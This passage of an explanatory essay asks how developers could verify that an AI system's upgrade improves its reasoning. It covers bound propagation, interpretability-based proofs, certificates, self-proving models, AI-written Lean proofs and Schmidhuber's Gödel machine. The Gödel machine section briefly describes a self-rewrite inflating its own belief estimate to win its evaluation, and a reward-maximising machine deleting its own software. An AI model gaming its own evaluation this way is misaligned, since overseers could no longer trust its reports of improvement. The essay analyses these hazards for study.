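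Bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks across two processors and used the simplest method for some of the inner layers. This hardly changed the final bounds for a network with two layers of 256 neurons, but it moved them by up to 5.6 for one with four layers and by almost 800 for one with six. All of these bounds were still correct, but those for the six-layer network were too loose to be useful. Saving memory mattered because checking one very wide layer, with about 4 gigabytes of weights, took almost 27 gigabytes.

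### What verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compete each year on a common set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report on the latest contest by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists networks of up to 138 million parameters. The largest is an image classifier, and the properties to be proved about it concern small changes to an image, in the easiest cases to a single pixel. One set of problems uses two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

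Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder to verify than simpler networks. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes this to attention, the part of a transformer that decides which pieces of the input to use. Attention multiplies computed values together and applies a function called softmax to the results, and both operations are hard to enclose tightly between straight lines. The model in Sketchpad is more than 11,000 times the size of either of those two small vision transformers, and Mohsenvand could check it only because each step had so few possible inputs.

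The properties are also narrower than correctness. The most common, local robustness, requires the network to give the same label to every image within a small distance of one it labels correctly. This property is defined exactly, but it covers only images near the chosen ones, because no formula picks out all pictures of a stop sign. Whether robustness is desirable depends on the task. Wing points out that a program looking for cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, while one inspecting new cars at a factory should detect it.

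*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that people who could formalize what makes a network correct would probably not need the network. Addition is an example, since it has a formal definition and adders already compute it. The easiest way to preserve the assistant's arithmetic through an upgrade is to have the assistant use an unchanged adder as a tool. The developers must then show that the successor sends the adder the right numbers, which still requires verifying the network's behavior.

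### Proofs built on an account of the internals

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no explanation of what the network has learned to do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find that explanation, and a correct account of the network's method can shorten a proof, much as the columns shortened the proof of addition.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 one-layer transformers trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run them all and measure the true accuracy. It averaged 99.92 percent, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network. They then examined how the networks worked internally and found that the networks attended most to the largest number and copied it.

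They used this account in two ways. First, attention forms a weighted average, and roughly speaking, if several cases all favor the right answer, so does their average. They could therefore replace each sequence of four numbers with simpler ones containing at most three different numbers, which cut the number of cases from on the order of 64^4 to 64^3. Second, for shorter proofs, they replaced parts of the network with approximations based on the account and assumed the worst about whatever the approximations left out.

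| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Every row uses the same networks, and only the accuracy that the proof can establish changes. The middle proof is a very good tradeoff, giving up less than five points of that accuracy to reduce computation by a factor of about four million.

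The loss in the last row comes from what the account leaves unexplained. A trained network contains many small deviations that look like noise. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason, so it must allow for the case where they all push the same way. If each of ten layers could double an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding as the main obstacle, and suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation.

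Later work has had mixed success. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives 120 rearrangements and 14,400 pairs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. It also helped settle a scientific dispute, because two earlier explanations of this kind of network gave no useful guarantee for any of them.

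These proofs took a great deal of manual work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that represents the activity in many layers of a network using a shared set of features. In a test on a 33-million-parameter model that wrote simple English stories, the method gave informative bounds for individual layers of one type, but the errors were too large for an informative bound on the whole model. No proof of this kind yet gives a useful guarantee for even a very small language model.

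A tighter bound would help with only part of the problem. The property in that work is a limit on how badly the model predicts the text in a given dataset. This is a formal specification, but a model that predicts text better does not necessarily reason better.

### Agreement with the predecessor

Where nobody can define the right answer, developers can still compare the successor with the predecessor. For networks that output numbers, a preservation property could be:

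for all inputs x in X, |New(x) − Old(x)| ≤ δ

where X is a chosen set of inputs and δ is the largest difference allowed. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to prove claims of this form. They join two networks at the input, treat the pair as one larger network, and use bound propagation to limit the difference between the outputs.

Each of their pairs was an image classifier and a "circuit", a stripped-down version meant to explain the classifier's behavior, but the same construction could compare a predecessor with its successor. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits chosen by testing agreement on sample images stayed within the allowed difference for all small changes to the images, while all the circuits chosen by proof did. Finding a circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average by proof, and less than a third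 of a second by testing.

Agreement with the predecessor is a poor requirement for arithmetic, because the successor would have to repeat any mistake the predecessor makes. Developers have no reason to accept this, since the formula at the start of this section defines the right answer independently of the predecessor.

Judgment often has no such formula. Suppose the research assistant has made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about whether an experiment is worth running, and 100 were mistakes, though nobody knows which. A successor that must agree with all 1,000 will repeat all 100 mistakes. If the developers allow up to 50 differences, the successor might correct 50 mistakes or add 50 new ones, so its total could be anywhere from 50 to 150. A proof that it made no more than 50 changes would be valid in either case. Raising the limit increases the possible improvement and the possible damage by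 the same amount.

Developers might instead require that the successor be right wherever the predecessor was right. This would protect good decisions and allow corrections, but developers lack the standard they need to identify the good decisions. Requiring agreement with the predecessor suits changes that should preserve its answers, such as moving a model to different hardware, but not upgrades meant to correct its judgment.

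Sketchpad can preserve the original model's arithmetic exactly. A switch multiplies the adapter's contribution by 0 or 1. At 0, the adapter adds nothing, and Mohsenvand confirmed that the outputs matched the original model's bit for bit. That guarantee doesn't apply at 1, where an early adapter changed how well the model predicted ordinary text by less than 1 percent but lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 16.4 points.

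The version that could hold a conversation had further training to protect its other abilities. It still passed all 2,446 arithmetic views, but it scored 49.1 percent on new school word problems, against 54.9 percent for the original model, even though one would expect exact arithmetic to help most on word problems. A gate that required only exact arithmetic would have accepted this upgrade.

### When Claude's answers got worse

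It can be hard to check that a system still behaves the same way, even when nobody is trying to improve it. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and applies strict standards of equivalence between them, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). Even so, three bugs in this infrastructure sometimes made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025.

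The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. At first they looked like normal variation, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, although in the worst hour the routing bug affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.

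Agreement between chip types was the right property here, and somebody could have written it down. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers when nothing is wrong. The requirement therefore has to be that, for every prompt, each type of chip produces any given response with nearly the same probability. No current verifier could prove this for a model of Claude's size, and one bad answer is weak evidence against it, because a model that is working correctly sometimes gives bad answers too. A proof about the model's weights also would not have covered the routing bug, which was in the system around the model.

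### Limits on steps, memory and tokens

Limits on resources are among the easiest claims to state. For every input x:

- steps(New, x) ≤ B
- memory(New, x) ≤ M
- tokens(New, x) ≤ T

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A limit on tokens often implies limits on computation and memory, because a transformer does a predictable amount of work for each token and stores a fixed amount of data about it. For example, at 100 kilobytes per token, 32,768 tokens need about 3.3 gigabytes.

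Developers can meet such a limit in two ways. One is to prove that the system finishes its work in time. In Sketchpad's long division, for example, the network guesses each digit of the answer from the leading digits and lowers the guess until it fits. A theorem by the computer scientist Donald Knuth shows that, once the numbers have been suitably scaled, the guess is never too low and is at most 2 too high. The network therefore makes at most two corrections per digit and ends with the correct digit.

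Alternatively, the surrounding code can count tokens and stop the model at T, which guarantees that the number of tokens never exceeds T. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid after any retraining. For the same reason, it can't help anyone judge whether the retraining was an improvement.

A system can stay within a resource limit and still produce nothing useful. In Mohsenvand's comparison, every model had a budget of 32,768 tokens per problem. Five open-weight models answered between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems, and most of their failures came from running out of tokens before giving an answer.

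A cutoff can also discard correct answers. In a separate test of Sketchpad on a laptop, all 200 answers were exact, but 16 took longer than the target of 12 seconds, the slowest taking 16.5. Stopping each run at 12 seconds would have met the target every time but lost those 16 answers. The verification contest has a similar rule. Kaulen and colleagues report that a tool which runs out of time on a problem is stopped and scores zero for it, so a tool could time out on every problem and score nothing without breaking a rule.

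Users care about seconds, but proofs usually count steps, and converting steps to seconds requires an assumption about the machine. Each step in Sketchpad takes about a tenth of a second on the laptop Mohsenvand used. A slower computer could stay within a step limit and still miss a deadline.

The limit alone is too weak a specification. A successor that stops at once and returns nothing satisfies all three formulas, just as the empty list satisfied "in order". A stronger specification requires that, for every x, New returns a correct answer within B steps. The adder meets this requirement because it returns the right sum after 64 columns. For "propose a useful hypothesis", nobody can define "correct", so the developers can specify only the limit.

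### Which claims about the assistant have a formula

The table applies these methods to the research assistant. "Open" means that a valid proof of the claim would not settle the matter.

| Claim | Formula available | Proof method | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums are correct | For all 64-bit a and b, New(a, b) = (a + b) mod 2^64 | Induction over carries, or a check of every view if a network works column by column | Whether the assistant chose the right sum to do |
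| Small changes to an image don't change its label | For all images within ε of a chosen one, the label stays the same | Bound propagation, with branch and bound if needed | Images far from the chosen ones, and whether the change should matter |
| Accuracy on a fixed task is at least p | The share of correct answers over a finite set of inputs is at least p | Running every input, or a shorter proof from an account of the internals | Which answers are wrong, and all other tasks |
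| The successor agrees with the predecessor | For all x in X, the outputs differ by at most δ | Bound propagation on the two networks joined together | Whether the predecessor was right |
| It stops within its token limit | For all x, tokens(New, x) ≤ T | A short proof about the code that counts tokens | Whether it has answered by then |
| It gives a correct answer in time | For all x, New returns a correct answer within B steps | A proof about the particular algorithm | Nothing further about those answers, but "correct" needs a definition |
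| It solves more problems | solved(New, T) > solved(Old, T), where T is here a fixed set of problems | Running both systems on every problem in T | Problems outside T |
| It chooses better hypotheses | None that is generally accepted | None | The whole claim |

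## Checking each answer instead of the reasoner

Developers who can't define better reasoning may still be able to check each answer it produces. They then don't have to prove anything about the successor's weights. The successor can be careless or even deceptive, as long as a wrong answer can't pass the check. This is probably the best way around the missing specification, and it already works on some very hard problems.

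Checking an answer has to be easier than finding it, since otherwise people could do the work themselves. Checking is often easier when the answer comes with a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm a claim without trusting whoever made it.

### A certificate for a greatest common divisor

Suppose the research assistant reports that 18 is the greatest common divisor (gcd) of 252 and 198, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. It supplies the numbers 4 and −5 as a certificate. The checker confirms two things:

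- 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18, so 18 divides both numbers;
- 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

The equation shows that no common divisor is larger than 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, so it divides their difference, which is 18.

Wrong answers fail one test or the other. The number 9 divides both 252 and 198, but adding and subtracting multiples of those numbers gives only multiples of 18, so no certificate for 9 exists. 36 passes the equation test, because 8 × 252 − 10 × 198 = 36, but it doesn't divide 198.

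Euclid's algorithm finds both the answer and the certificate. It divides 252 by 198, then keeps dividing the previous divisor by the remainder, which gives remainders of 54, 36, 18 and 0. The last nonzero remainder, 18, is the gcd. Working backwards gives 18 = 54 − 36 and 36 = 198 − 3 × 54, so 18 = 4 × 54 − 198. Since 54 = 252 − 198, this equals 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The checker needs none of these steps and would accept 4 and −5 even if the assistant had guessed them.

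A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. Another example decides whether a map can be colored with two colors so that neighboring countries differ. It returns such a coloring or, if none exists, a ring of an odd number of countries, each bordering the next. Colors would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible when the number is odd.

A bug in a certifying algorithm can produce a bad certificate, but a correct checker will still reject a wrong answer. It would also reject wrong answers caused by faults in the infrastructure around a model, such as the three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Developers can verify the short checker once and use it unchanged through every later upgrade.

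### Models that prove their own answers

A language model that scores 90 percent on algebra tests may still be wrong about the problem a student has just given it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training the model to prove each answer to a verifier, an ordinary program that people write and analyze. The model receives an input x and gives an answer y. The verifier may then ask questions over several rounds before it accepts or rejects the answer. If F(x) is the correct answer, the verifier must meet two conditions:

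- Completeness: some prover can convince the verifier of F(x) for every x.
- Soundness: for every prover, every x and every y other than F(x), the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.

"Every prover" includes one that has the verifier's code and unlimited computing power. The guarantee therefore holds for any successor, however large the upgrade, and nobody has to prove it again.

Asking random questions lets a verifier check some claims that have no known short certificate. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a protocol for showing that no relabeling of the dots turns one network of dots and lines into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from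 their labels, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover is right only half the time. A prover making a false claim has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

Soundness doesn't guarantee any correct answers, so Amit and colleagues also measure verifiability, the share of typical inputs for which the model gives an answer and proves it correct. If that share is β and the soundness error is s, the model is correct on at least β − s of typical inputs. An upgrade to the model can lower β but can't raise s.

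They tested the idea on gcds, using the same kind of certificate as above, for which s is zero. They trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
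| Answers with certificates and some of Euclid's steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best method left about 2.6 percent of answers correct but unproved, and a user who insisted on proof would have to reject them. The run that trained by reward took more than a month, while each run that included Euclid's steps took about 75 minutes. The models trained on those steps also proved some answers that needed more steps than the examples had shown, and these proofs were as good as any others, whatever the models had learned.

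The experiment is evidence that models can learn to supply certificates, though a computer can easily find a gcd without a neural network. Each ability required its own training and a verifier that people had to supply.

Amit and colleagues regard the now common method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of their own, and report its use in medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. But the training method is more widespread than the guarantee. Such rewards often depend on comparing the model's answer with a known one, which isn't possible when a user asks something new. Other researchers have trained the verifier as well as the prover, in one case to make a language model's answers easier for people to follow. A trained verifier can also make mistakes, so using one brings back the problem of trusting a network.

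For tasks that need only an approximate answer, Amit and colleagues also define a version in which the verifier must reject only answers that are too far from correct, such as a count of prime numbers that is off by more than a fixed amount. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies such approximate proofs for evaluating models. Someone still has to define the distance from a correct answer, which is easy for a count but hard for a hypothesis.

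### The Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Mathematics has the most general certificates, because a formal proof can certify any statement that follows from the axioms. In November 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs for a problem open since the late 1970s.

The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both combine n! products, and the permanent adds the ones that the determinant subtracts. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the determinant has shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows only as a power of n. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, which is what VP ≠ VNP means over ordinary numbers.

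According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any power of n, because n^k = 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

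Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's model wrote a 70-page paper and a Lean version of about 73,000 lines in 324 files. No mathematician had checked the argument by hand when it came out, but people could find out whether the theorem is true without doing so. They had to trust Lean's proof checker and read the formal statement and its definitions, such as what counts as an operation. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, notes that the Lean proofs establish correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

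So people can rely on a result from a system that is much better than they are at this kind of mathematics, even if the system seldom succeeds. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, some of them with Lean proofs. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. For the results with Lean proofs, the failures elsewhere don't matter, because a failed attempt doesn't produce a valid proof.

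Someone still has to read the formal statement carefully. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or models encoding the wrong theorem, as happened in the faulty benchmarks described earlier. A Lean proof may also establish less than the paper it accompanies. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), when OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve, its Lean proof gave a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Either bound disproves the hypothesis, but someone who relies only on the checker should quote the weaker one.

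A new theorem is unusually clear evidence of a cognitive upgrade. If the successor proves something that the predecessor repeatedly failed to prove, developers don't need a definition of reasoning to know that it has done something new. But they still can't tell how it will do on the next problem, or on one that can't be stated in Lean.

### Checking a learned rule

Some upgrades are general rules that the system will apply to many later questions. Confirming that a rule's answers are right supports the rule less strongly than it supports those answers, because a false rule can lead to many right answers.

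*CogRSI* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this with rules for reasoning about what other people know. The system reads a story, marks which characters witnessed each event, and consults a short set of written rules when its readings of the story disagree. A language model looks at the system's mistakes and proposes adding, revising or retiring a rule. The strictest acceptance tests keep a change only if it raises average accuracy by more than 3 percentage points over three trials of 80 questions. One version also tests changes on 96 pairs of stories that differ in a single fact about who could see what.

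The researchers then checked whether the rules were valid. They built a formal model that determines who believes what in a room where characters can come and go, fall asleep, move an object, look into a container or whisper something true or false. Its 6,000 small worlds gave about 85,000 questions with known answers. The researchers had two other language models translate each rule into code, without showing them whether the gate had kept it. A rule counted as invalid if both translations gave the same wrong answer to any question that the rule covered.

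Of 573 proposed rules, 286 were invalid and 44 were valid. Another 159 almost never applied, and the translations of the remaining 84 disagreed too often for a verdict. Of the rules with a verdict, 86.7 percent were invalid. Under one rule that the system kept, roughly, if B was present at an event, A believes B knows the result. This fails when B was in the room but asleep. The training stories never included a sleeping character, so no accuracy trial could have exposed the mistake.

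Accuracy didn't help separate valid rules from invalid ones, and the paired stories didn't fix this. Valid and invalid rules changed accuracy by nearly the same amount. Of the 28 rules that had a verdict and would have passed the 3-point test, only three were valid.

Even so, the rules were useful. On 800 pairs of questions from a different source, the system got 96.6 percent of pairs right with the rules learned with the paired stories, compared with 94.5 percent with a principle written by experts and 94.0 percent with no principle. On a broader set of eight benchmarks, it did slightly worse with the rules than with the experts' principle. The system seems to treat the rules as hints. Giving each rule another rule's conditions made almost no difference, and on stories chosen to expose a rule's error, the rule changed a right answer to a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time.

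A single exception among thousands of questions is enough to make a rule of thumb "invalid", which is a harsh standard that many sensible human rules would also fail. An exception matters more if developers copy the rule into another system that follows it literally. The check was possible because a single room is simple enough for a complete formal model. Nobody has such a model of good scientific judgment, so the research assistant's rules for choosing experiments couldn't be checked the same way.

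### Questions without short certificates

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with each other. Finding such a group is extremely hard, but a list of the 300 names is a good certificate that one exists, because a program can quickly check all 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a general way to give a short certificate that no such group exists, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is a way.

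Interactive proofs can, in principle, settle this question. Amit and colleagues cite a theorem that such proofs can settle any yes-or-no question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory. But the prover may have to do an astronomical amount of work. For a narrower class of problems, both the prover and the verifier can work efficiently.

A more capable successor might therefore prove more answers of this kind correct. It still couldn't prove that a hypothesis is the best one to test next, because the soundness condition refers to F(x), and nobody has defined F for that question.

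### Choosing the question

A checker accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 in the same way as a proof of VP ≠ VNP. If a research assistant were judged by its number of certified answers, it could score very well by producing a million certified gcds while contributing nothing.

Researchers had judged VP ≠ VNP worth proving decades before the AI proved it. Aaronson describes it as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. If the developers of the research assistant want it to choose its own problems, certificates will protect them from false results but not from a poor choice of problems.

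### Proof without understanding

In 1985, as a new graduate student, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow worked through a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He tells the story in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), and says he really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

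Zero-knowledge proofs, from cryptography, are a more extreme case. Someone answers a series of random challenges that would be very hard to answer without having a proof. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* explains that experts could use this method to become practically certain that a person has a proof of a famous conjecture, while learning nothing about the proof except a limit on its length.

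People often work to understand an AI-written proof only after it is finished. Within days of OpenAI's result on the exponential-time hypothesis, two researchers had posted their own versions, which were simpler but proved weaker bounds. Readers needed these versions to understand the result, though the Lean proof was enough to verify it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded by requiring every 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Both authors and reviewers may still use AI. The video is a sensible but imperfect test, since an author could rehearse an explanation that a model had written. Lean can check the proof but not the explanation, so reviewers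 have to judge whether the author understands the work.

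## Better reasoning defined as higher expected utility

People want a research assistant to choose good problems because good choices lead to better results. Perhaps, then, developers can skip defining good reasoning and write a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and count an upgrade as better when it raises the expected value of that number. This definition of "better" is instrumental because it treats reasoning only as a means to an end. The same formula would cover faster arithmetic, a new axiom and a better way of choosing hypotheses.

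*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a complete design based on this idea. The Gödel machine needs a proof that a rewrite of itself will have higher expected utility before it makes the change.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine runs two programs side by side. Bas Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group who worked on building one, called them the solver and the searcher in Muehlhauser's (2013) interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The solver does the useful work and can initially be any existing program. The searcher looks for rewrites of the machine, including rewrites of itself, and for proofs that they would help.

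Schmidhuber's main example of a utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its surroundings, t is the current time step, T is the last one, and r(t) is the reward at step t. E_μ is an average over possible futures, weighted by the probabilities μ. The machine may know only that μ belongs to some set M. Developers can use another formula, such as the worst-case reward.

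The searcher reasons from axioms that the developers put into its code:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory | Unless the program jumps, the pointer to the next instruction rises by 1 |
| Rewards | The value of inputs and the cost of actions | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input reads 11 |
| Environment | How the surroundings respond to the machine's outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
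| Initial state | The software that the machine starts with | Bits 7 to 9 of memory start as 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula above |

Other axioms cover arithmetic and probability. The machine can hold a full description of its own code without circularity, much as a program can print its own source code.

The searcher looks for proofs by running many small programs that write them. A program can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording a value it has observed in the machine's memory, so it can't insert an invalid step. Shorter programs get more running time. If programs are built from ten possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets about 1 part in 10^20 of the time, so the search can take 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order of growth because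 this factor stays the same however hard the proof is. The factor is still enormous, and he hopes the machine will find a proof that a faster searcher is worth installing.

The searcher's goal is a proof of the target theorem, which has this form:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(keep searching at time t₁)

If the searcher proves the theorem with enough time to spare, the machine waits until t₁ and then hands control to the new program. The theorem specifies a particular time because checking and switching take a while, and a rewrite that would help now may not help later.

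### A speed-up in a life of 100 steps

Suppose a machine will run for 100 steps and earns 1 point for each task it solves. Each task takes 5 steps, so it will solve 20. The searcher finds a rewrite that cuts the time per task to 4 steps but takes 10 steps to install. That leaves 90 steps, enough for 22 whole tasks, so the machine adopts the rewrite. If installation took 25 steps, the remaining 75 would be enough for only 18 tasks, and the machine would not adopt it.

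The rewrite raises the total as long as installation takes no more than 16 steps. If installation takes 17 to 20 steps, the total is 20 with or without the rewrite, so the target theorem is false. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the theorem, with ≥ in place of >, that would let the machine switch in this case.

The result also depends on how many steps remain. With 40 steps left, carrying on yields 8 tasks, while spending 10 of them on the rewrite yields 7. The machine would therefore refuse a rewrite that it would have adopted at the start. Most people would say that the faster method is better in both cases, but the formula measures whether adopting it raises expected utility.

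These sums assume that the searcher won't find anything else. Suppose that at step 10 it will find another rewrite, which also takes 10 steps to install but cuts each task to 3 steps. Waiting for it yields 2 tasks in the first 10 steps, none during installation and 26 in the remaining 80, or 28 in all. Adopting the 4-step method now would yield only 22 if doing so deleted the searcher. The target theorem is false in this case, so the machine waits.

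The value of "keep searching" thus includes the value of every rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal. His theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, starting the accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. A single proof also covers later rewrites, because their effects are part of the expected utility.

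The guarantee is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests. It compares a rewrite only with what this searcher would otherwise go on to do, so a rewrite can qualify even if a far better program exists that the searcher would never find. This comparison also makes the proof harder, because the machine has to put an upper limit on what its own future search could achieve. Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, writes that assuming a searcher able to compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating", and that if a Gödel machine would amount to general AI, building it must be as hard as building general AI. But Schmidhuber points out that the searcher only needs to show which option is better, without calculating either utility exactly. For example, if the machine will run for a long time, doubling the speed of a common subroutine is clearly worth the few steps needed to install the change.

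### A better way of choosing hypotheses

The speed-up proof is almost entirely about the machine. The code and the hardware axioms determine how long a task takes, and the environment matters only because the proof requires that a new task always be waiting. If only 20 tasks arrived during the 100 steps, no speed-up could raise the number completed above 20.

Now suppose the rewrite changes how the research assistant chooses hypotheses. Each experiment takes 5 steps, and the assistant earns 1 point when an experiment confirms a hypothesis. Old picks hypotheses at random from a long list, and 30 percent of its picks are right, so its 20 experiments should earn 6 points. New always picks the simplest hypothesis left. Installing it takes 10 steps, which leaves time for 18 experiments. If its picks are right with probability p, it should earn 18p points, which is more than 6 when p is above one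 third.

Nobody can work out p from the code or the hardware, because it depends on what the world is like. The proof needs an axiom about the environment, and the verdict depends on which one the developers choose:

| What the axioms imply about p | New's expected points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| p is 0.5 | 9 | Adopt |
| p is 0.2 | 3.6 | Refuse |
| p is 0.5 or 0.2, with equal probability | 6.3 | Adopt |
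| p is 0.5 with probability 40 percent, otherwise 0.2 | 5.76 | Refuse |
| Nothing | Unknown | Refuse, for lack of a proof |

The rewrite is the same in every row, but moving ten percentage points of probability from one kind of world to another is enough to reverse the verdict. If the axioms give p as 0.5 when it is really 0.2, the machine has a valid proof but loses 2.4 points on average by acting on it. Schmidhuber's condition that the axioms be consistent doesn't prevent this, because consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world.

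The machine can try to learn p. Schmidhuber expects it to run experiments when the information is worth the resources needed to get it, and it can use what it observes in its proofs. But if 9 of the last 18 simple hypotheses were right, the machine can't infer anything about the next 18 unless an axiom connects the past with the future. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that earlier work on self-modification, including the Gödel machine, has this gap and leaves open how well a modified learner will generalize.

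Schmidhuber lists several possible environment axioms. A very broad one allows every probability distribution that a computer could calculate. A narrower one, the Speed Prior, gives low probability to worlds that are hard to compute, and the narrowest describes a single, fully predictable world. He is right that all such assumptions can be formalized, but developers still have to choose one. Narrower assumptions support more proofs but are more likely to be false. By assuming that simple worlds are likely, developers also largely decide which hypotheses the assistant should prefer. They had hoped to avoid defining a good choice of hypothesis, but they end up writing much of that definition into the environment axioms.

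### Choosing the utility function

The remaining difficulty is choosing the rewards. Giving a point for each confirmed hypothesis favors testing things everyone already knows, as does defining quality as the probability of being true. Rewarding only surprising discoveries would prevent this, but then somebody has to define "surprising" and decide how much each discovery is worth.

Even with a well-chosen utility function, higher utility doesn't always mean better reasoning. In environments Schmidhuber calls uninteresting, a Gödel machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible, so it may delete most of its software, including the searcher. The instrumental definition would count this loss of intelligence as a cognitive upgrade. In another of his examples, a machine with a 100-year life spends 10 years building faster hardware, which could raise its utility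 a great deal without changing how it reasons.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a system has higher utility from proving that it can answer questions that were previously beyond its resources. The machine that went from 20 tasks to 22 gained utility but still couldn't solve any new kind of task.

The instrumental definition is probably the right one for developers who care only about results and can state which results they want. It is less useful to developers who want an assistant that understands more, or who can't put a value on a discovery before they have seen it.

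Once the machine has a utility function, the design protects it well. The machine can replace the function only if the replacement scores better by the old one, so it can't switch to a function that gives huge rewards for nothing. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber build this into a formula in their 2012 chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*. The formula evaluates a possible future state using the machine's current utility function, but it uses the future state's model of the environment so that the machine can benefit from what it will have learned by then.

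Read literally, this would let a rewrite influence its own evaluation. Suppose a rewrite installed the new way of choosing hypotheses and also set the assistant's estimate of p to 0.9. The formula would then give 16.2 points, whatever p really was. Using the assistant's present beliefs would avoid this problem, but an assistant that wrongly believed p to be 0.2 would expect only 3.6 points and refuse the rewrite, even if p were really 0.5 and the rewrite would earn 9. Evaluating an upgrade to a system's judgment therefore requires choosing whose beliefs to use, and a utility function doesn't specify them.

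### Improvements without a proof

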